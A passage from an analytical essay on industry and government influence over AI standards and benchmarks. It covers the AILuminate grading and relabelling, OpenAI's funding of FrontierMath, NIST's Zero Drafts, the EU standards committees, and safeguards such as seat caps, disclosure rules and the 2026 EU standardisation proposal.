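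The trial version used a single model, Meta's Llama Guard, to judge answers, and Meta employees also took part in the working group. When people checked 660 answers that Llama Guard had flagged as unsafe, they disagreed with 302 of the flags. Version 1.0 uses several models as judges, partly to avoid favouring the maker of any one of them.

The newer judges still raise many false alarms because MLCommons tuned them to miss as few violations as possible. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this affects the grades much less because the same bias affects the reference. That would be true if false alarms rose in proportion to real violations. But most answers are acceptable, so every system may get a similar number of false alarms, which would push relative scores towards 1.

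Suppose a chatbot actually violates the rules in 1% of its answers and the reference does so in 0.5%. The chatbot's relative score should be 2, which is Fair. If the judges also mistakenly flag 1% of acceptable answers, the measured rates become 1.99% and about 1.5%. The relative score falls to 1.33, which is Good. The same errors would prevent an unusually safe chatbot from being graded Very Good. Ghosh and colleagues warn that one system's range of uncertainty can span several grades.

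The overall grade also gives every violation the same weight. A chatbot that left out 240 disclaimers would have the same 2% violation rate as one that helped 240 people with chemical weapons. The difference would appear in the separate grades MLCommons publishes for each hazard, but not in the overall grade.

### From "moderate risk" to "good"

The labels changed between v0.5 and v1.0. The table compares the v0.5 labels, as reported in AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024), with the v1.0 labels, which MLCommons still uses on its benchmark page.

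| Violations compared with the reference | Trial version, 2024 | Version 1.0 and current |
|---|---|---|
| Less than half as many | Moderate-low risk | Very Good |
| 0.5 to 1.5 times | Moderate risk | Good |
| 1.5 to 2 times | Moderate risk | Fair |
| 2 to 3 times | Moderate-high risk | Fair |
| 3 to 4 times | Moderate-high risk | Poor |
| More than 4 times | High risk | Poor |

The limits became stricter, so a system with 3.5 times as many violations as the reference moved from the second-worst grade to the worst. But the label for an average system became much more favorable, changing from "moderate risk" to "good" with no change in the system's relative score. A company would gladly advertise the newer label and would probably leave out the older one.

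Avoiding the word "risk" is sound. Ghosh and colleagues define it much as the EU AI Act does, by probability and severity, but their benchmark measures neither. It counts answers to invented prompts, so "high risk" would have overstated the results. "Good" has a similar problem, though, because the stated purpose of the grade is to help someone decide whether to release a system.

The change meets several of the five tests for definitional capture. Companies gained from it, they had access to the group that made it, and two dated versions show what changed. A neutral alternative, such as "similar to reference", was also available. But there is no documented link between a company and the wording. Ghosh and colleagues do not explain who proposed the new labels or why, and no company is known to have published a paper asking for them. The stricter limits also count against the idea that companies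 simply got what they wanted.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

OpenAI paid for most of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI introduced its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on the benchmark when other leading models scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding only after o3 was introduced.

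Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published after complaints in January 2025, explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set whose solutions it would not receive. Under the contract, Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems but needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else.

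Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's role publicly. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them did not know. The Decoder reported that most of the more than 60 mathematicians had believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

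A mathematician deciding whether to contribute might well care that an AI developer would own the result. The delay also meant that readers could not have known that the company with the record score had seen most of the questions and answers.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained its models on the FrontierMath problems, learned from them in other ways, or influenced which kinds of mathematics they covered. Tamay Besiroglu, an Epoch AI director, replied to the original complaint, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. But a verbal agreement is hard to enforce, and a company could learn from a test without training on it, for example by choosing the version of a model that scores best.

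In January 2025, Epoch AI was still completing its main safeguard, a planned set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would see the questions but not the solutions. An unexpectedly low score on this set could suggest that a model had benefited from the solutions to the other problems.

Fifty problems are enough to detect only a large difference. A model that can solve 25% of such problems would usually score between about 13% and 37% on a random set of 50. If it scored 25% on the rest of the benchmark and 18% on the withheld set, the gap could easily be due to chance.

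Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started, and to publish such arrangements itself. It kept OpenAI's funding, and OpenAI commissioned additional, harder problems. This is a sensible compromise if Epoch AI keeps its promise, because good problems are expensive and academic funding is scarce. The arrangement also matters beyond mathematics, since Anthropic's capability index adapts an Epoch AI scale.

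### NIST writes the first draft

In March 2025, NIST, the US federal standards agency, announced a pilot project called Zero Drafts. The project gives the government an advantage that companies usually have, which is writing the first draft of a standard. NIST collects comments on a topic, publishes an outline and then a full draft, and submits the result to a private standards body as a proposal. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* says the standards body receives the text "at an advanced stage".

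Public employees write the first version of a zero draft, whereas a developer's employees wrote the first draft in the earlier "AI incident" example. A university or consumer group can comment on a zero draft without joining a committee. Large companies can still send longer and better-researched comments than anyone else, and the private body can rewrite the text afterwards under its usual rules.

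NIST's definition of its first topic changed before a committee saw it. ANSI (2025) listed the original subject as documentation of "system and data characteristics for transparency among AI actors". By September, NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) referred to documentation of datasets and models. The first full draft, published in July 2026, is titled "Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

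The intended audience became wider. An "AI actor" might be an employer that buys a hiring tool, whereas public documentation is also for the applicants the tool rejects. The subject arguably became narrower, because a hiring tool is a system built on a model, and a developer could document the model well without explaining how the tool ranks people. Public documents may also contain less than a supplier would tell a customer in confidence.

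NIST says it chose the topics based on comments from interested parties and adjusted them to avoid overlapping with other standards projects. This explains the general direction, but it doesn't identify any particular comment that led to the change from "AI actors" to the public. Companies might have preferred public templates because they reveal less, and campaigners because more people can read them.

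The second topic, AI testing and evaluation, changed in a way that leaves more decisions to companies. The original title included "methods and metrics", but the later outline describes a general framework based on requirements that each organisation sets for itself, and NIST does not plan to focus on specific methods. Two developers could follow that framework and test for different things, with one counting wrong legal advice as a failure and the other counting only missing disclaimers. The change may have nothing to do with lobbying, since a general framework is easier to apply to systems as different as chatbots and medical scanners.

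NIST had also offered to map the terms people use for AI systems and the organisations involved with them. It left that topic out of the pilot but may return to it.

### When the government changes the words

The US government also has an interest in the wording. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned NIST's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name and making the centre the industry's main point of contact for testing commercial AI.

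Three months earlier, Wired had reported a change to the agreement that organisations sign to join the institute's research consortium. The new version removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST wanted members to contribute, and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. Companies that wanted to take part had to accept terms the government had written, whereas the usual concern is that industry influences the government's terms.

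In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that organisations use to decide which risks to look for. This is better evidence of an attempt to change a definition than anything known about AILuminate, because the plan identifies the words, the document and the office that wanted the words removed.

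Its effect depends on how NIST interprets it. The framework also asks organisations to manage "harmful bias", which could include a hiring tool that rejects qualified people who have been ill. NIST could delete only the named terms, or it could treat bias as part of the same subject and delete that request too.

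## Safeguards and how well they have worked

Standards bodies designed most of their safeguards to restrain companies, so the safeguards offer little protection when a government changes the wording, as the White House told NIST to do. Even against companies, a typical rule blocks only one form of influence. A limit on committee seats does not address a consultant with an undisclosed client, and a rule that reveals the client does not stop the company from writing the first draft.

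### A cap on seats

ANSI, which represents the United States at ISO, also accredits American standards bodies. It expects a balance of interests on any committee that votes on a standard. Usually, no interest category may hold more than a third of the seats on a committee voting on safety standards, or more than half on other subjects. Committees commonly use three categories: producers, users and "general interest", which includes academics, consumer groups and others.

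On a 24-seat committee, producers can therefore hold eight seats. Suppose the committee votes on a definition of "AI incident" that includes fraud, approval requires two-thirds of the votes cast, and all eight producers vote no.

| The other 16 members | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All vote yes | 16 of 24 (66.7%) | Passes |
| One abstains | 15 of 23 (65.2%) | Fails |
| One votes no | 15 of 24 (62.5%) | Fails |

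The cap stops developers from passing a definition on their own but leaves them one vote short of a veto. A consultant could supply that vote. If the committee classifies consultants as "general interest", one who advises a developer takes a seat meant for someone else while the committee still looks balanced.

Whether a committee meets ANSI's one-third limit also depends on who counts as a user. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 54 of the people it identified on JTC 21, the European AI committee, came from companies. That is 38%, which is over the limit if all companies count as one group. But ANSI puts companies that make a product and companies that buy it in separate categories. If 30 of the 54 worked for AI developers and 24 for their customers, developers would hold only 21% of the seats, and the committee would comply.

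The user of a hiring tool, in this sense, is the employer that buys it, not the applicants it rejects. The employer wants a tool that works, so it will sometimes oppose the developer. But the two may agree on other points, such as how to define "high-risk", since a wide definition creates duties for both.

In May 2026, the confederation of German employers' associations (BDA) asked the EU to recognise employers as representatives of the public interest. Its paper *Arbeitgeber besser an europäischer Normung beteiligen* (2026) objects that the current regulation names only the workers' side. The request has some logic, because employers and unions often negotiate as equals in EU policy. But on a committee writing a standard for hiring tools, granting it could put the tools' buyers in the group that is supposed to speak for the people affected.

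Developers can dominate the drafting of a standard even when the vote on it is balanced. If only five of 24 members write anything, and four of those five work for developers, the other members will mostly react to the developers' text.

### Naming employers and clients

A committee can't enforce a cap on seats without knowing whom its members represent. IEEE ran into this problem with its 802.20 working group, where members voted as individuals on a mobile broadband standard. Intel and Motorola, which backed a competing technology, complained that supporters of Qualcomm's technology dominated the group and that some participants had not disclosed their ties.

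In June 2006 IEEE's standards board suspended the group until October, citing possible dominance and a lack of transparency. It then brought in new officers without a stake in the outcome and made participants declare their affiliations. In 2007 it gave each company a single vote, however many people the company sent. IEEE approved the standard in 2008, but by then the industry had largely settled on other technologies.

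Under IEEE's current rules, a participant is affiliated with their employer and with anyone else who pays for or sponsors their work on the standard. If a developer pays for a consultant's time on the committee, the consultant therefore has to name the developer, not just the consultancy.

If JTC 21 had had the same rule, the convenor would have learned that the experts from seven countries who reportedly shared a line manager had the same employer.

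Developers can also avoid disclosure. A developer could pay a consultant a general retainer for "strategic advice" and leave the standards work out of the contract, or fund a small association that sends its own expert. And disclosure does not limit the influence of companies whose participation is already public. MLCommons names the companies in its AILuminate group, but outsiders cannot tell which of them, if any, wanted "moderate risk" to become "good".

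Disclosure takes little effort and improves most of the other safeguards. The European Ombudsman has asked the Commission to press for more transparency from the bodies writing AI standards, though she cannot compel the Commission to act.

### Making new voters wait

The fire protection association now makes new members wait 180 days before they can vote at its meetings. In the conduit case, the panel approved the plastic tubing about five months before the members voted, so under this rule the steel companies would probably have had to start recruiting before they knew the panel's decision.

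IEEE's networking committees base voting rights on attendance instead. A newcomer normally gains the vote at the third plenary meeting they attend, and the committees hold three a year, so the wait is at least about eight months. This is a stronger test than paying a fee on time, because someone who has already attended two meetings, each a week long, has at least had a chance to learn what the vote is about.

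It also costs more, which burdens small groups more than large companies. Suppose each meeting costs $2,000 per person in travel. Bringing in 23 voters, the number who joined the Swedish group shortly before its Office Open XML vote, would cost $138,000 by the third meeting. Microsoft could have afforded that, although it would have struggled to keep the recruitment quiet for eight months. A consumer group would pay $6,000 to secure one vote, and that might be its whole travel budget.

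Waiting periods therefore hinder a sudden influx of voters and favor existing members. They would have made no difference to the ISO tobacco committee, where industry experts had been attending for decades. If a committee adopts a waiting period while companies hold most of the seats, it may protect the companies' majority from newcomers.

### Limits on conflicts of interest

Medicine has stricter rules about who may sit on a panel. Under the US Institute of Medicine's 2011 standards for clinical guidelines, members with conflicts of interest should be a minority, the chair should have none, and funders should stay out of the drafting. These limits are meant to keep a sponsor's money from influencing the people who choose the wording. But the standards are only recommendations, so the medical societies that appoint panels can decide how closely to follow them.

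Limits on financial ties also don't address the attachment researchers can have to a result without being paid for it. In 2017 the American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and other groups lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. That raised the share of US adults who met the definition from about 32% to 46%. The American Academy of Family Physicians declined to endorse the change, partly because the panel's chair had led the steering committee of the main trial supporting it.

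The EU code of practice is the nearest equivalent in AI, since the Commission chose its 13 authors partly because they had no financial interests at stake. They still made assessing the risk of discrimination optional after Google and Microsoft asked for this. Drafters who take no money from companies can still be convinced by a legal argument or worry that companies will refuse to sign.

A strict ban on experts with conflicts of interest would exclude many of the people who know how frontier AI models behave, because they work for the companies that build them. It could also exclude university researchers, who often depend on those companies for grants or computing power. Some medical panels compromise by letting specialists with conflicts answer questions but not vote. For the hiring tool in the earlier examples, a developer's engineer could explain which measures of unfair rejection give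 stable results, and people without a stake would choose the measure and the limit.

### Paying weaker parties to take part

The EU also funds groups that could not otherwise afford to attend. Its grants reportedly average about €1.37 million a year for the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC. Small Business Standards, which supplies the convenor of JTC 21's drafting group on risk and quality management, also receives EU funding.

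If each specialist costs €100,000 a year, including travel, ANEC's grant would pay for 13 people and ETUC's for three or four. These specialists have to cover every subject that affects consumers or workers, from toys and ladders to protective clothing. JTC 21 alone could occupy all of ETUC's funded specialists, because it has five working groups.

The grants help with the cost of attending, and they have evidently brought capable people to the meetings. But ANEC and ETUC have no vote in European committees. To affect a ballot, they have to persuade national committees, where in some countries companies hold more than half the seats. The wider meaning of "harm" in the European quality management standard suits consumer and worker groups, but the public record does not show whether they proposed it.

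Public funding creates its own dependence, because the groups rely on the institution whose decisions they may want to criticise. This funding also follows official priorities. EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), a press release from three business associations, reports that small firms fear the next regulation will support them only for work on standards that the Commission has requested. That would be a serious gap in AI, where many of JTC 21's standards closely resemble ISO/IEC ones. A group funded only for the European stage would arrive after an international committee had written most of the text.

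### Taking company votes away

In October 2022 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to reserve the key decisions on standards requested by the Commission for national standards bodies from the EU and the European Economic Area (EUbusiness, *EU agrees upgrade for European standardisation system*, 2022). These decisions include accepting a request, starting a project and adopting the finished standard.

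The amendment matters most at ETSI, where companies vote on its own standards but not on requested ones. It also prevents national bodies from outside the area, such as Britain's, from deciding the result.

Under the amendment, companies still take part in the drafting and in the national committees that decide how each country votes. A large company that used to cast its own votes at ETSI can now try to persuade several national committees, and any success will appear in the result as a country's position. The amendment may therefore have reduced companies' formal power while making their remaining influence harder to see.

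The only other way the public can reach the national bodies is by commenting on drafts. CEN (2025) counted 31 national bodies, or 91.2% of its members, with an online platform for comments, one more than in 2024. Anyone can use these platforms without joining a committee or paying a fee. But commenters see only the draft, not the alternatives the committee rejected, and must find any weaknesses in a 60-page document during the 12-week enquiry.

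### Review, and the power to write a substitute

A public authority can also check the finished text. The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 is the best example of this working, because officials noticed that the standard's meaning of "risk" did not fit the law. JTC 21 could not have forced them to accept it by a vote.

Industry complains that review is slow and unpredictable. A German position paper on the reform, *Revision der Verordnung (EU) Nr. 1025/2012 zur europäischen Normung*, describes the system for assessing harmonised standards as unworkable in practice. It calls for time limits on the Commission's own steps and for one office with overall responsibility. These requests are reasonable, because a committee can spend years on a text and then wait months to learn that an official objects to one clause. Such delays can hold up sales even for companies that have no wish to capture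 the process.

The Commission can go further by adopting common specifications, its own technical rules. The AI Act allows this when, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline or their standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines, which arguably met the first condition, but the Commission said in early 2026 that it had no plans to write a substitute.

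The Commission's power to write the rule itself may have some effect even when unused. If a group of developers is prolonging an argument because it prefers no standard to a strict one, delay is less attractive when the Commission might step in. But this works only if the developers believe the Commission would do so, and they have little reason to believe it after two missed deadlines and a postponement of the law itself.

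*Common Specifications*, from the Swedish trade authority Kommerskollegium, recommends using common specifications only in well-defined exceptional cases, with clearer safeguards for transparency and inclusiveness in how the Commission drafts them. These safeguards matter because companies lobby the Commission too, and most of its senior officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Without published drafts and comments, a common specification could be easier to influence than a standard, because a company would have to persuade a few officials instead of many countries.

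Some groups want the present bodies to stop developing the standards that the EU requests. At a March 2026 hearing summarised in EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), the European Disability Forum pointed to the financial barriers it faces and called for an accountable body to develop them instead. Private bodies could still write other standards.

A milder version would have a public authority make the choices about values, such as how many unfair rejections are too many, and a standards body write the method for counting them. EU tobacco law already works this way. Legislators capped tar at 10 mg and left the measurement method to ISO, but the method turned out to matter more than the cap. An authority that wanted control over "unfair rejection" would therefore also need to decide which applicants the test includes and whether it measures each group separately.

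### Social responsibility and Do Not Track

Two standards bodies have tried to include nearly everyone concerned in a project. Participants in ISO's project on social responsibility reached agreement, but those in the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) project on online tracking failed to.

ISO began work on ISO 26000, its guidance on social responsibility, in 2005. It sorted participants into six groups: industry, government, labour, consumers, non-governmental organisations, and a group for researchers, consultants and others. Each country could send up to six experts, ideally one from each group. ISO put Brazil and Sweden jointly in charge so that a richer country would not lead alone, and a fund helped participants from developing countries attend. By the end, about 450 experts from 99 countries had taken part.

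National bodies approved the text in 2010 by 66 votes to 5, with 11 abstentions. It defines social responsibility as an organisation's responsibility for the impacts of its decisions and activities on society and the environment. This definition covers much more than charitable giving and applies to governments and unions as well as companies. An industry committee writing alone would have had little reason to choose it.

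ISO 26000 contains no requirements. ISO says it is not for certification or for use in regulations or contracts, so no company can fail it. The participants gave up some of the standard's force to reach agreement, and a company could accept a wide definition because it imposed no obligations.

In 2011 W3C set up a group to standardise Do Not Track, a signal that a browser sends to each website when its user does not want to be tracked. The project would have cost companies money. Browser makers, advertising companies, privacy campaigners and academics joined the group. The signal was simple, but the group had to decide what a website must do on receiving it.

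Suppose someone reads about diabetes on a news site and then visits a shoe shop's website, and one advertising company has code on both pages. Privacy campaigners wanted the signal to stop the company from linking the two visits. Much of the advertising industry wanted it only to stop the company from using that link to choose advertisements. Under the industry's version, the company could have kept a record that the person had read the diabetes article and used it for other purposes, as long as it showed them ordinary shoe advertisements.

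The industry was also divided, because a definition aimed at companies that follow people across sites affects some businesses more than others. An independent advertising network collects almost all its data as an outsider on other companies' pages. A company that owns a search engine, a video site and an email service can learn a lot from its own pages, so a rule about outsiders restricts it less.

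In 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Advertisers replied that a default was not a user's choice, which gave them a reason to ignore the signal. The chairs of the W3C working group rejected an advertising industry proposal in July 2013, and in September the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of American trade groups, left the group. The remaining members published a definition of tracking, based on collecting data about a person's activity across different contexts. Few websites followed it, and W3C closed the group in January 2019.

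| | ISO 26000 | Do Not Track |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to companies of a wide definition | Very little | Potentially a large loss of advertising income |
| Legal duty to comply | None | None |
| Effect of a company leaving | Small, since the text required nothing | Large, since the signal needed its cooperation |
| Result | A wide definition without requirements | A definition that few websites applied |

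Broad participation gave both groups a fuller account of the problem, but it could not make the advertising companies accept a definition that hurt them, because they could leave and continue as before. California later addressed a similar problem through privacy rules that require businesses to treat certain browser signals as a request to stop selling or sharing personal data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that included allegations that it had ignored these signals.

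A developer that leaves JTC 21 or refuses to sign the code of practice still has to obey the AI Act, so its position is closer to Sephora's than to the advertisers' in 2013. It is better off staying and arguing for a narrow definition.

### The Commission's 2026 proposal

On 6 October 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 one that governs CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Speed was a major motive. The Commission counts slow standard-setting among the ten worst barriers in the single market, according to *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* by KAN, a German body that follows workplace safety standards. The Commission estimates that its changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

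The table sets the main changes against the problems in the earlier cases.

| Proposed change | Influence it could reduce | How a company might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Standards bodies publish everyone with an interest who helped to develop each standard | Hidden affiliations | Take part through a consultancy, if the list need not name clients |
| Standards bodies have stronger duties to ensure that small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities take part | Committees with few outsiders | Keep control of the drafting |
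| The Commission sets clearer deadlines for requested standards | Deliberate delay | Supply a finished draft when time is short |
| Common specifications become a clearer fallback | A stalemate that leaves no standard | Lobby the Commission instead |
| Other standards organisations may contribute in urgent or highly specialised areas | The three European bodies' control of the work | Promote a body with friendlier rules |

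The duty to publish participants does the most to address the complaint about JTC 21. *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), by ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek organisation that promotes open technology, describes it as covering every standard and other document the bodies produce. The duty would apply to newly designated organisations as well as the existing three.

The list's value will depend on how the law requires it to identify participants. A list that identifies people only as "expert, appointed by Germany" would add little to what JTC 21's members can already see. Listing employers would show that the seven experts with the same line manager work for one company, and adding paying clients would show who pays the consultants. Even with the fullest list, the public could not tell who asked for which wording.

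The provision on outside organisations is riskier. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ welcomes it because many important software standards come from bodies that the EU does not formally recognise, some of which work very openly. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, also expects open-source communities to benefit. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, which has long campaigned for open standards. Small open-source projects have rarely had the money or patience for national committees, so the change could bring in people the present system leaves out.

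Designating more bodies to write the standards the EU requests could also bring in consortia that give companies more power. MLCommons, for example, might seem a natural candidate because AI testing is highly specialised and often urgent, but its non-profit members cannot vote. Researchers have found that companies using sponsor-friendly standards bodies make fewer concessions to users. If a designated body could decide on a requested text under its own rules, the EU would partly undo the 2022 amendment. Lawmakers could prevent this by applying the same voting rules to every body that accepts a request.

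### Objections from industry and small firms

Manufacturers had opposed new standards bodies before the proposal appeared. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, wanted the number of European standards organisations to stay the same, arguing that adding more would dilute industry's contribution. The German position paper asked the Commission to send requests only to the three existing organisations and rejected common specifications as a parallel structure.

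Those companies know the existing system and have influence in it, so their preference is unsurprising. But their concern is reasonable, and it applies even more to organisations with fewer resources. If work on AI moved from one committee to four organisations, a large developer could hire more people, while ETUC would have to cover four times as many meetings with the same three or four specialists.

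Small firms shared the concern about fragmentation. Small Business Standards, SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation said in October that the EU should use common specifications and newly designated bodies only as a last resort. They supported digital tools and the idea of giving legal effect to technical specifications, which are quicker to produce than full standards. They also noted that the proposal broadly keeps the current framework for including stakeholders.

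The three associations worried mainly about funding. The proposal would put into law the free public access to standards that the Court of Justice has required, and standards bodies earn part of their income from selling documents. The associations want a guarantee that the lost income will not be made up from the budget for sending small firms' experts to committees. Otherwise small firms could read finished standards for free but have less chance to help write them. *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (Peixoto, 2026) presents a further paper, from December, in which the associations asked for stronger representation.

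ΕΕΛΛΑΚ noticed that Omnibus IV, a separate package of product laws, sets out a different procedure for adopting common specifications. Unless lawmakers align the two procedures, a company might face different conditions for a machine and for the software in it. The Parliament and the Council are now examining the proposal and can change it before it becomes law.

### What the safeguards cost

Almost every safeguard takes time. ISO 26000 needed more than five years to reach its final ballot. ISO and IEC would have cancelled it under their current limit of 36 months plus at most one extra year. A committee with six kinds of participant has more disagreements to settle than one full of engineers from similar companies, and it is set up partly to bring out those disagreements.

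But delay also means that the people a standard is meant to protect wait longer for that protection. The proposed reform would not have prevented the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules, because a four-year process starting with the Commission's request of May 2023 would have ended in May 2027, nine months after the original date for the rules on hiring tools.

The Commission's remedy is to set deadlines, which may conflict with its aim of broader participation. A large developer can put more engineers on a late draft, while a charity that has just found out about the project cannot. When a committee is running out of time, a member with a complete text also has an advantage. Ecma's finished draft of Office Open XML benefited from the fast track in much the same way. Deadlines would do less harm if the committee published its early drafts, so that outsiders could start work before the formal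 enquiry.

Safeguards that exclude people also remove their expertise. This loss is easiest to accept when the choice is mainly about values, such as whether 200 unfair rejections in 10,000 applications are tolerable. It is much harder to accept when the question is technical, such as whether an automated judge can reliably recognise a dangerous answer about chemistry. A panel without developers might choose a test that looks strict but measures very little.

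The last drawback is that review and common specifications give the final say over a term to officials, who have interests of their own. Commission vice-president Stéphane Séjourné said when announcing the reform that "those who set the standards shape the technologies, products and markets of tomorrow". The proposal also aims to promote European interests in international standard-setting. A Commission with that aim might be tempted to define "systemic risk" so that it weighs more heavily on American models than on European ones, or to relax a definition that is slowing down a European company.

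A government can also change a definition faster than a committee can, as the White House's instructions to NIST suggest. Supporters of public control can answer that voters can remove a government but not a trade association. But the meaning of "harm" in a technical annex will decide few elections, so officials need much the same safeguards as companies: published drafts, a record of who asked for each change, and written reasons for rejecting alternatives.
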